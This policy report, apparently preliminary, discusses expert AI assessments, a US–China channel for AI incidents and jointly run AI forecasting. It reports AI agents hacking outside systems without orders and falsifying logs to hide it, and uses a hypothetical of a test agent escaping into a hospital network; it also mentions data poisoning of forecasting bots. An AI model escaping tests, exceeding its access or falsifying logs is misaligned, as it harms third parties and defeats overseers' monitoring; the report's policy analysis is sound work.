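| UN AI panel, preliminary report | Secretary-General and General Assembly | Members | Under five months |

The IPCC is slow mainly because research, writing and several rounds of review take up most of the eight years. Its approval sessions last only a week or two. But a body that needs nearly 200 governments to agree on every sentence cannot easily issue a correction between reports. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025, between its annual editions. Independent authors can still be slow if they insist on unanimity among themselves, which is why the twelve experts on Iran needed five months.

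The loss of bluntness from line-by-line approval is easier to see. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an American economist who had helped to write it. The chapters kept the material, but few ministers read them. NATO and Russia had similarly left Iran unnamed in their statement at Lisbon. A text on AI approved line by line would probably lose its most useful sentences first, those about particular companies, military uses or one country's lead over another.

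In return, governments have a stake in the text they approve. Their negotiators have argued over each sentence, so they know the material and find it awkward to call it foreign propaganda later. But governments that approve a text may still not accept its consequences. In October 2018 governments approved an IPCC summary on warming of 1.5°C line by line. At the climate talks in Poland two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

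When experts control a report's text, governments can disown it more easily. The United States refused to back the 2026 AI report, so American officials can truthfully say their government never agreed to it. But the refusal did not stop or soften the report, as it could have under a consensus rule. Independence seems better for warnings, which lose value with delay, provided that experts from the rival states have helped write the text and are willing to defend it at home.

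Governments could also respond separately, without a veto over the authors, by each publishing a note that says which findings it disputes and why. American and Soviet scientists did something similar with their seismic data in 1959, and because the record showed where they differed, later measurements could test both sides' claims.

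## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a message channel for AI incidents, which are serious accidents, losses of control or harmful acts involving an AI system. The United States had endorsed neither of that year's scientific assessments of AI, but the channel commits it to much less because neither government has to sign a common judgment. By mid-November the two governments had not published any rules for the channel.

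### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary.

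That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already wanted this policy regardless of the other's position, so the negotiators only had to settle when and where to announce it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University rates the statement more highly. In his chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), he calls it a clear red line and suggests that Britain, France and Russia adopt it too, although he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

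MacCarthy and Schonander trace the return to talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, said that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organizations, none of them Chinese, use the model to repair their own systems, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

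Over the summer, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into outside systems without anyone ordering them to. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI entered Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked outside sites (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

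Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Greer kept chip export controls out of the talks, although they were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Chinese officials did not publicly respond to the proposal. The state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges only as candid, in-depth and constructive.

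*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the 2026 talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although they had already held one in Geneva. The 2026 delegations were closer in rank than those in Geneva, but the four officials named in reports all worked on trade or finance. MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted senior officials and technical experts to meet together.

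On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue would next meet by November. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

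### The November meetings

Bessent gave his fullest public account on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that he hoped to build the channel and would raise it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. More than six weeks after the White House announcement, the channel still had to be negotiated.

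Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". NPR found no details of what the guardrails would be, according to its report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), published by KJZZ. According to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece, Trump had told NBC that the two leaders favored guardrails at least on a minimal basis, and when asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

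Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA pointed out that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance.

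So far this understanding rests on one official's word. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with it but much more general. A government could also easily keep the promise in form only, by having an officer approve a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

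The dialogue's next round was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two sides had set it for the 27th and that officials were preparing it within the trade talks. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. By then, the presidents had met twice since the September talks without announcing how the channel would work.

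### What the two governments had left open

The White House's September document did not say which agency would run the line or what kinds of incident it would be used for, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. It also gave no starting date. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had also left undecided what a message must contain.

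The most detailed proposal is Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the research group IAPS soon after the Beijing summit. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system breaks down, falls under someone else's control, serves a harmful purpose or acts unexpectedly, putting people or property in danger and calling for an "urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and attacks that one state clearly carries out against the other, which Karson and Koh would handle elsewhere.

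Others have different views on which incidents the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specializes in China, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do heavy economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought any incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

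### An agent in a hospital network

Chan's hospital example shows how much depends on these definitions. In it, an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes from the test and gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu.

The company and the hospital could each detect it, but each would have only part of the information. The company could see that its agent had escaped but might not know where it had gone, especially if the agent falsified its logs, as the agents in July tried to do. The hospital would see an intruder without knowing that it was an AI system or who had built it. Chinese investigators might trace the connection to an American server, but that would prove little because people anywhere can rent one.

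The threshold determines when a message is due. The table applies four proposed thresholds to the example. Its entries are inferences, because none of the proposals includes a worked case.

| What the agent has done | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger | Karson and Koh's definition | US proposal of 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the network and read files | Message due | Not due | Probably not due | Unclear |
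| Shut down admissions, so that ambulances go elsewhere | Already due | Due | Arguable, since lives are at risk but the response may be local | Unclear |
| Spread to dozens of hospitals | Already due | Already due | Due | Almost certainly due |

Only Triolo's trigger would produce a warning while the hospital could still prevent harm. It would also produce far more messages, because unauthorized access is common and most of it never hurts anyone. To handle this volume, Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use, building on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. An agent that had only read files might then call for a routine notice to technical staff, while an agent that had closed a hospital would need an urgent one.

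Karson and Koh want the messages to follow a standard template and point to existing models such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. In the Chengdu case, a useful message would give the time of the escape, the network addresses and accounts the agent was using, the software flaw it had exploited, and whether the company had shut it down. The hospital could check several of these details against its own records, much as a radar crew can check a launch notice against its screen. It could not check the claim that nobody had ordered the break-in, but the technical details would help it lock the agent out even if nobody in Beijing believed the rest of the message.

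Sending the message would also reveal sensitive information. It would show that an American company has an agent able to break into a hospital, and it would identify a flaw that Chinese hackers could use against other unpatched systems. The time between the escape and the message would show how closely the company watches its agents. A Chinese reply with details of the intrusion would similarly reveal how well Chinese hospitals monitor their networks. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and keep out intelligence and questions of blame. That rule is hard to apply to the first message, because its most valuable content is that the agent is American.

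The least developed part of the proposals is what the receiver should do after getting a message. Karson and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, so China would have no obligation to the sender. A duty to acknowledge the message would take almost no effort to meet, but Norway did not ask Russia for an acknowledgment in 1995.

If the agent had been Chinese and the hospital American, the channel might work less well. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source, so users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. An agent running on a Chinese model could belong to a criminal in a third country, and neither the developer nor the Chinese government would have any logs of what it did. The victim's side would then have to send the first message, asking whether Beijing knew anything about the agent. Chinese officials could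 easily take this as an accusation or an attempt to find out what they know.

### When a warning makes things worse

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, worries that governments will increasingly see system failures as signs of hostile intent, because autonomous and opaque systems make it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack. Telling the other government that a failure was an accident is supposed to help, but whether it does depends on how likely a state that had attacked the hospital on purpose would be to claim the same thing.

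A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to the United States and think it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. Suppose also that an attacker would send a false notice 20 percent of the time, and that after a real accident the American government would learn of it and send a notice 60 percent of the time. Then

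P(attack | message) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25 percent

The table repeats the calculation for different rates of honest notice, and also shows the chance of an attack when no message comes.

| Share of accidents that the sender's government reports | Chance of attack after a message | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 47% |
| 60% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 18% | 89% |

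In the first row, the American government rarely hears about accidents in time, so a message is more likely to be an attacker's cover story than an honest notice, and the Chinese side would be right to become more suspicious when one arrives. In the last row, a message is reassuring, but silence is strong evidence of an attack, even though one accident in ten would still go unreported. A missing launch notice could likewise make a harmless launch look like an attack.

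The rate of honest notice could well be low, because the company in the example would have its own reasons to keep quiet. American state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a company that expects the same will consult its lawyers before it tells the government anything. Triolo therefore thinks that both governments must require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home before they agree on a threshold for telling each other. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would not wait for it to improve, because setting up the channel will take time.

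The argument for starting now is reasonable for building the line, training staff and agreeing on a template, but weaker for urgent notices about live incidents. Until companies have to report incidents promptly, such notices would be rare, and each government would have to guess whether the other's silence meant guilt or ignorance.

### Who should answer

The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Karson and Koh doubt that either would work for AI incidents. A call on the military link requires 48 hours' notice, and neither line has staff who could judge what an AI failure means. The lines have also failed when relations were bad. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after an American bomb hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after American and Chinese military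 aircraft collided near Hainan.

They would have civilian agencies run the new channel. The State Department, which already runs the US nuclear risk reduction center, would lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which assesses the security of models before their release. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working. Triolo also expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, whom he would place in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

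In practice, Bessent and He Lifeng chaired the September round, and the trade talks have so far provided the framework for preparing the next one. This gives the channel powerful sponsors but also ties it to the most contentious part of the relationship. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, a channel run by the same officials would be an obvious thing to suspend.

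Karson and Koh also warn that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to see the risk as roughly equal, so that neither regards the channel as a favor. The September agreement is mildly encouraging on this point, because China accepted a channel in principle even though chip controls were off the table.

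### How much either side will give

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He argues that both countries have reasons to hold back, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that even a mechanism for managing crises, with agreed red lines, was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. The two governments announced a channel sooner than MacCarthy and Schonander expected, but so far they have not agreed on red lines.

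The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group in Washington, asked the two governments to set up an "AI red phone", define a genuine security threat from AI, form a working group on slowing the most advanced development, and publish their research on controlling AI systems. It also asked for a joint statement of concern from the two presidents. Chinese state television had called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition, so there was some common ground on the definition, but there was less on slowing development. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

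A more achievable first step would be to review an incident that is already public. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the center, thinks the way to influence China is to show honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. Such a briefing would reveal less than a notice about a live incident, because much of the story is already known. The two sides could also use it to draft the message Washington should have sent if the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and to see which details each would have refused to include.

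## Jointly run AI forecasting

AI forecasting uses AI systems to estimate the probability of future events, and people later score the estimates against what happened. No rival governments are known to run such a system together, so the idea is still a proposal. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September would carry news of an AI incident after it had begun. A joint forecast would give both governments an estimated probability of an AI incident, a collision at sea or a border clash in advance.

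Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, suggests that China and the United States explore how AI could support conflict mediation and early warning. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, from the British research group Forethought, argues that AI forecasters with strong, trusted records could help "align expectations between parties". The closest existing work is *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a report that the Institute for Security and Technology wrote with the forecasting platform Metaculus. It gives human forecasters' probabilities for escalation between the United States and China, but it is one-sided because the two American organizations wrote the questions.

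### How an AI forecast is made and scored

Metaculus holds tournaments in which AI programs, called bots, and human experts answer the same questions. Its own bots follow a simple routine, published in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). A program searches the news and gives a language model a summary, the question and the exact rules for deciding the answer. The model writes down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, and then gives a probability. The program does this five times and combines the results.

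Stronger forecasting systems add steps. Cassi AI's system splits a question into smaller ones, drops old or irrelevant search results, gives the remaining results to several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Mantic, a British company, gives its system paywalled data, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

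Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Shortly before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Sentinel (2026), a group that watches for global emergencies, published its human forecasters' odds of an American strike.

| Strike by | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 38% | 0.38 |
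| End of March | 66% | 0.12 |
| End of June | 79% | 0.04 |

The 38 percent forecast for 8 March scored worse than a coin toss, but an official who read it would still have had a serious warning, because the chance of such a strike in most fortnights is tiny. A single outcome cannot show whether 38 percent was the right probability, so Brier scores are informative only when averaged over many questions.

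### Accuracy against human experts

Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of 0 is a draw. The last column converts the average score back into a probability ratio.

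| Tournament | Bots' average score | Probability the bots gave the actual outcome, compared with the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | 1% lower |

The 2026 gap is too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

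AI systems did better in later results. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported no statistically significant difference between Cassi's system and superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41 percent of the time. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AIs, and other AIs came second and fifth.

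The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the best AI forecasters might need another six months to catch the best humans, although several people in the field told him progress was faster. By November, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the best AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

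Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the July result. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its main objection is sound. The institute compared current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in 2024, and used a statistical adjustment to account for the two-year gap. The institute itself says this adjustment grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for the autumn.

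A more important objection for warning is that participants see a recent price or crowd estimate for half of the benchmark's questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 out of 100 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not. Always answering 50 percent scores 50. Most questions about a rival's navy or missile force have no active market, so a joint system would often have to forecast without a price.

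The best systems do more research than these simple models and would probably lose less accuracy without a market price. There is also some evidence that AI helps most where few people are forecasting. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found that language models improved existing forecasts more in thin markets and small crowds than in busy ones.

### Forecasts of war and political violence

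There is less evidence on how well AI forecasts war, and it is less favorable. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two older models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 22 countries. Given a country's name and a 30-day period, the models had to predict whether conflict deaths would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level.

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries whose conflicts got the least English-language news coverage for their size. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, missing all five real escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Both models had apparently learned which countries are violent, but this did not let them predict when violence would grow.

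A simple statistical formula using eleven figures about recent violence, with no country names, predicted escalation better than Llama or GPT-4o. On a score from 0 to 1 that rises with real escalations caught and falls with false alarms, the formula got 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. Always predicting escalation also got 0.33. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the formula's alarms were still false.

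Today's forecasting systems read the news before they answer, so Nemkova's main test is weak evidence of how well they perform. But when she also gave both models the previous three months of event counts, their overall scores fell, GPT-4o's by half, which suggests that they could not interpret the added data.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models on the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. It reconstructed eleven moments in the first days of the war and asked the models 42 questions about what might follow, giving them only the news available at each point. Some models predicted escalation before the fighting started. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters, such as energy supplies, than on political signals and unstable leadership, and at first they predicted a quick end to the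 conflict.

The researchers chose the eleven moments in hindsight, and each was a turning point. Their study therefore shows how models reason when something important is happening, but not how often they would raise an alarm in a quiet month. The models' weakness on political signals is a problem for joint warning because a government in a crisis mainly wants to know what the other side means by its actions.

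### Too few catastrophes to score

Suppose one model puts the chance of a nuclear crisis between two rivals at 0.1 percent a month and another puts it at 1 percent. The chance that ten years pass without a crisis is 89 percent if the lower figure is right and 30 percent if the higher one is. Ten years without a crisis would favor the lower figure by only about three to one, even though the two models disagree by a factor of ten. A model that always gave a zero probability would have a perfect Brier score for those ten years.

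The way developers build forecasting bots makes this problem worse. Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sound advice for its tournaments, where two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions turned out no, but a system tuned to win them may be slow to recognize a sudden break from the status quo. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the benchmark questions answered so far are mostly short-term.

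Testing on past crises is a substitute, but a language model's training data may include the outcome. Li and colleagues cite research finding that telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not work reliably. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus tournaments and other studies, cautions against trusting claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on such tests. Companies can restrict a system to data from before the event, but this does not remove what the underlying model learned in training.

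A better substitute is to score the model's forecasts of common events that tend to precede the rare one. Two navies may have one serious collision in twenty years but dozens of unsafe approaches each year. If a model predicts the approaches well, the navies can trust its collision forecasts, but only partly, because a collision may also require a mistake that does not occur in ordinary approaches.

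The most useful questions for governments are conditional, such as whether the risk of a collision would fall if both navies kept further apart. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and its experts still thought them worse than top humans. Conditional forecasts can also mistake correlation for cause. Navies may move apart because they are already worried, so the months when they keep their distance could be the most dangerous, even if distance itself makes them safer. The institute is testing whether AI can tell cause from correlation in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing.

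### Four ways to run a joint system

| Design | What each side gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, with probabilities exchanged | Its figure, and perhaps its reasons | Either side can send a false figure |
| One open model on public data | Nothing secret | It adds little to what each side could learn alone |
| Joint computation on secret data | Whatever the answer reveals | Neither side can check the other's data |
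| Outside operator | Its secret data, to the operator | Both sides must trust the operator |

The easiest arrangement is for each government to answer an agreed list of questions with its own model and send the other its probabilities. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of American political scientists, shows what such an exchange could look like. It prints forecasts and reasons from three commercial systems beside those of human experts. One company produced its forecasts in mid-June and the others in July, so some differences may only reflect newer news. Rival governments would need to agree to make their forecasts on the same date.

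Tiwari and colleagues studied how to combine two forecasts. If g is the forecast a government already has and f is another system's, the combined figure is

h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ is the weight given to the disagreement. Past questions supply the best value of λ, which depends on whether the gap between the forecasts has tended to correct errors in g. The other system does not have to be better. In a test on 4,974 questions, the best language model had a Brier score 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, yet adding the models improved those forecasts by about 3 percent. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast first, the improvement available from combining them roughly halved.

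Each government should therefore finish its forecast before seeing the other's. To commit to its figure without disclosing it, each could first send a digital fingerprint of the figure, then release the figure itself after receiving the other's fingerprint. The gain might be smaller than in the study if both governments used similar models trained on similar text.

A single model that used only public data would not require either side to share secrets. Both sides could hold a copy, feed it the same figures and check that they get the same answer. Judging by Nemkova's formula, such a model could be simple enough for an official to see which figure raised the estimate. A large language model would be harder to check even if its developer published it in full, because nobody can work out its assumptions by reading billions of numerical settings. The main limitation of a model based on public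 data is that either government could run it alone. It would be useful as a common starting point for discussion, much as the Vienna network supplies seismic data without a shared verdict.

Joint computation on secret data would let both governments contribute information they would never hand over. Cryptographers can split each side's data into random-looking pieces and calculate a result from the pieces, so neither side sees the other's data. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a related idea, in which a secure AI system acts as an intermediary for information too sensitive to share directly.

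The result itself can still reveal what a government entered. If one government puts the probability of a collision at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent, and they use this method to average the two, the result is 11 percent, and the first government can work out the second's figure. If the computation reveals only that the average is above 10 percent, the first government still learns that the second's figure is above 18 percent, while the second learns nothing. Either side could also enter a series of false figures and use the results to narrow down the other's number. A calculation on many inputs, such as ship positions and alert levels, would reveal less about each.

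*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to the START arms treaties, under which the United States and Russia used special equipment to protect secrets while monitoring each other. The precedent is useful but limited, because inspectors can count missiles but not intentions. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), developing hardware for checking AI systems also carries a risk, because it may require rivals to disclose how their existing hardware works.

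An outside operator could receive both sides' data and publish only a forecast, somewhat as American technicians reported to Egypt and Israel. Finding a suitable operator would be hard, because the leading forecasting companies sell to investors and some bet on prediction markets. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, was trading on the prediction market Kalshi, starting with $100,000. An operator that learned of a naval crisis before the news became public could make a lot of money by trading on it.

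The operator would also need strict rules about when to publish. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games, an AI that knows a defender's situation and can reveal it leaves the defender worse off than having no AI. For example, if an AI announced a country's defenses whenever they were strong, to discourage an attack, an attacker that heard nothing would conclude that the defenses were weak. The AI could avoid this harm by always staying silent, but nobody would believe it would do so unless it was committed to silence beforehand. A forecasting operator should therefore publish on a fixed schedule, whatever the forecast is.

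### A collision at 2 or 20 percent

Suppose countries A and B use separate models to forecast the chance that their ships will collide in a disputed sea within 30 days, then exchange the forecasts. A's forecast is 2 percent and B's is 20 percent.

A's odds are 1 to 49 and B's are 1 to 4, about twelve times higher. By Bayes' rule, to justify moving from A's figure to its own, B would need evidence about twelve times as likely to appear before a collision as before a quiet month. B may have such evidence, or it may be using a different definition, a worse model or a false number.

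The two governments could ask each other questions to find out which.

| Question | What the answer might explain | What the answering side may hide |
|---|---|---|
| A asks: does your figure include coast guard and fishing vessels? | The sides were forecasting different things | Whether some fishing boats work for B's navy |
| A asks: how many close approaches did your ships record last month? | B has seen dangers that A has not | Where B's ships and sensors were |
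| B asks: which patrols and exercises did you assume? | A expects to stay away, and B does not know it | Unannounced voyages and submarines |
| B asks: what will your captains do if a ship crosses their path? | A assumes that its ships will give way | Standing orders |

Suppose A had counted only warships, and its figure rises to 8 percent once it includes the coast guard and fishing boats. B's odds are now about three times A's, so A's narrower definition explained much of the gap. If B then reports 30 close approaches last month and A recorded 11, A has learned that its own records miss most of them, and neither side has revealed a plan.

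The remaining gap may exist because B has ordered its captains to hold course in future encounters, which would raise the real risk, and its model used that order. A would then learn from the 20 percent figure that there was danger and that B had changed something. A could estimate what B was hiding by running a model on public data and comparing the result with B's figure. A sudden jump in B's forecast that nothing in the news explained would be especially revealing.

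The central difficulty of exchanging probabilities is that a forecast is more useful to a rival if it draws on private information, but sharing it could then reveal that information. A government that understood this would have a reason to leave its secrets out of its forecast, and the rival would then learn little from it.

B could also have exaggerated to persuade A to cancel its patrols. One month without a collision would be weak evidence of this, because an honest 20 percent forecast still leaves an 80 percent chance of no collision. But if B forecast 20 percent every month for a year and the forecasts were honest, there would be only about a 7 percent chance of no collisions all year. Regular scoring would therefore discourage steady exaggeration, though it could not catch a one-time lie told in a crisis.

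### How a joint system could fail

A rival could plant false information for the other side's model to read. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, which draws on talks among experts from the five recognized nuclear powers, lists manipulated early-warning systems and poisoned data among the ways a war could start. Forecasting bots seem vulnerable to this because they get much of their information about a question from a news search, and a state can easily publish false news.

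Metaculus found that bots using the same model with different search services scored about the same. A government could therefore run several services side by side and look for unusual differences without losing accuracy, though nobody was trying to deceive the bots in that test.

Withheld information may be harder to notice. Uneven news coverage provides a natural experiment in missing information, because reporters miss some wars almost entirely. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language articles for each violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 for each one in Israel. The two models failed at both extremes, in opposite ways. A government that kept journalists out of a border region could deliberately create the same kind of gap.

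Models from different countries may also judge geopolitics differently, but the forecasting results are only indirect evidence on this. In Metaculus's spring comparison of models using the same instructions, the best entry from the Chinese company DeepSeek came fifth, with an average score of 7.2 against 11.3 for the winner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The margins of error overlapped, which suggests similar general skill, but the questions ranged from car sales to elections and would not show a bias about Taiwan, for example. Nemkova's two models were both American but erred in opposite directions, so national origin is not the only source of disagreement.

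Scoring offers a partial remedy. In Tiwari and colleagues' method, λ, the weight on a model's disagreement, can differ for each kind of question. If a rival's model has consistently misjudged naval incidents, the best weight may be zero or even negative, and with a negative weight its forecasts can still improve the combined figure. This works only when the bias is steady and the events are frequent.

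The list of questions can reveal as much as the answers. The American report on nuclear risks includes a question about whether either country will have put a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028, which shows foreign readers what American specialists worry about. A government would reveal more by proposing a question about the failure of one particular satellite. Scoring can also be slow, since the neural network question relies on information that is public by 2038.

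Rivals could hide which threats worry them by agreeing on a long, standing list that mixes sensitive questions with dull ones. They could also let a model write the list from public news. The newest forecasting systems can already generate their own questions, according to Mantic cofounder Toby Shevlane in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Finally, officials may ignore the forecasts. At a conference described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How Should Policymakers Use Forecasting?* (2026), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the superforecasters, argued that prominent experts gain little from giving numbers and can lose status if they are wrong. They prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. A joint forecast would remove that protection, because the rival would keep a record of every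 figure. An official who had dismissed a 20 percent warning before a collision would be embarrassed by the record, and so might prefer not to have one.

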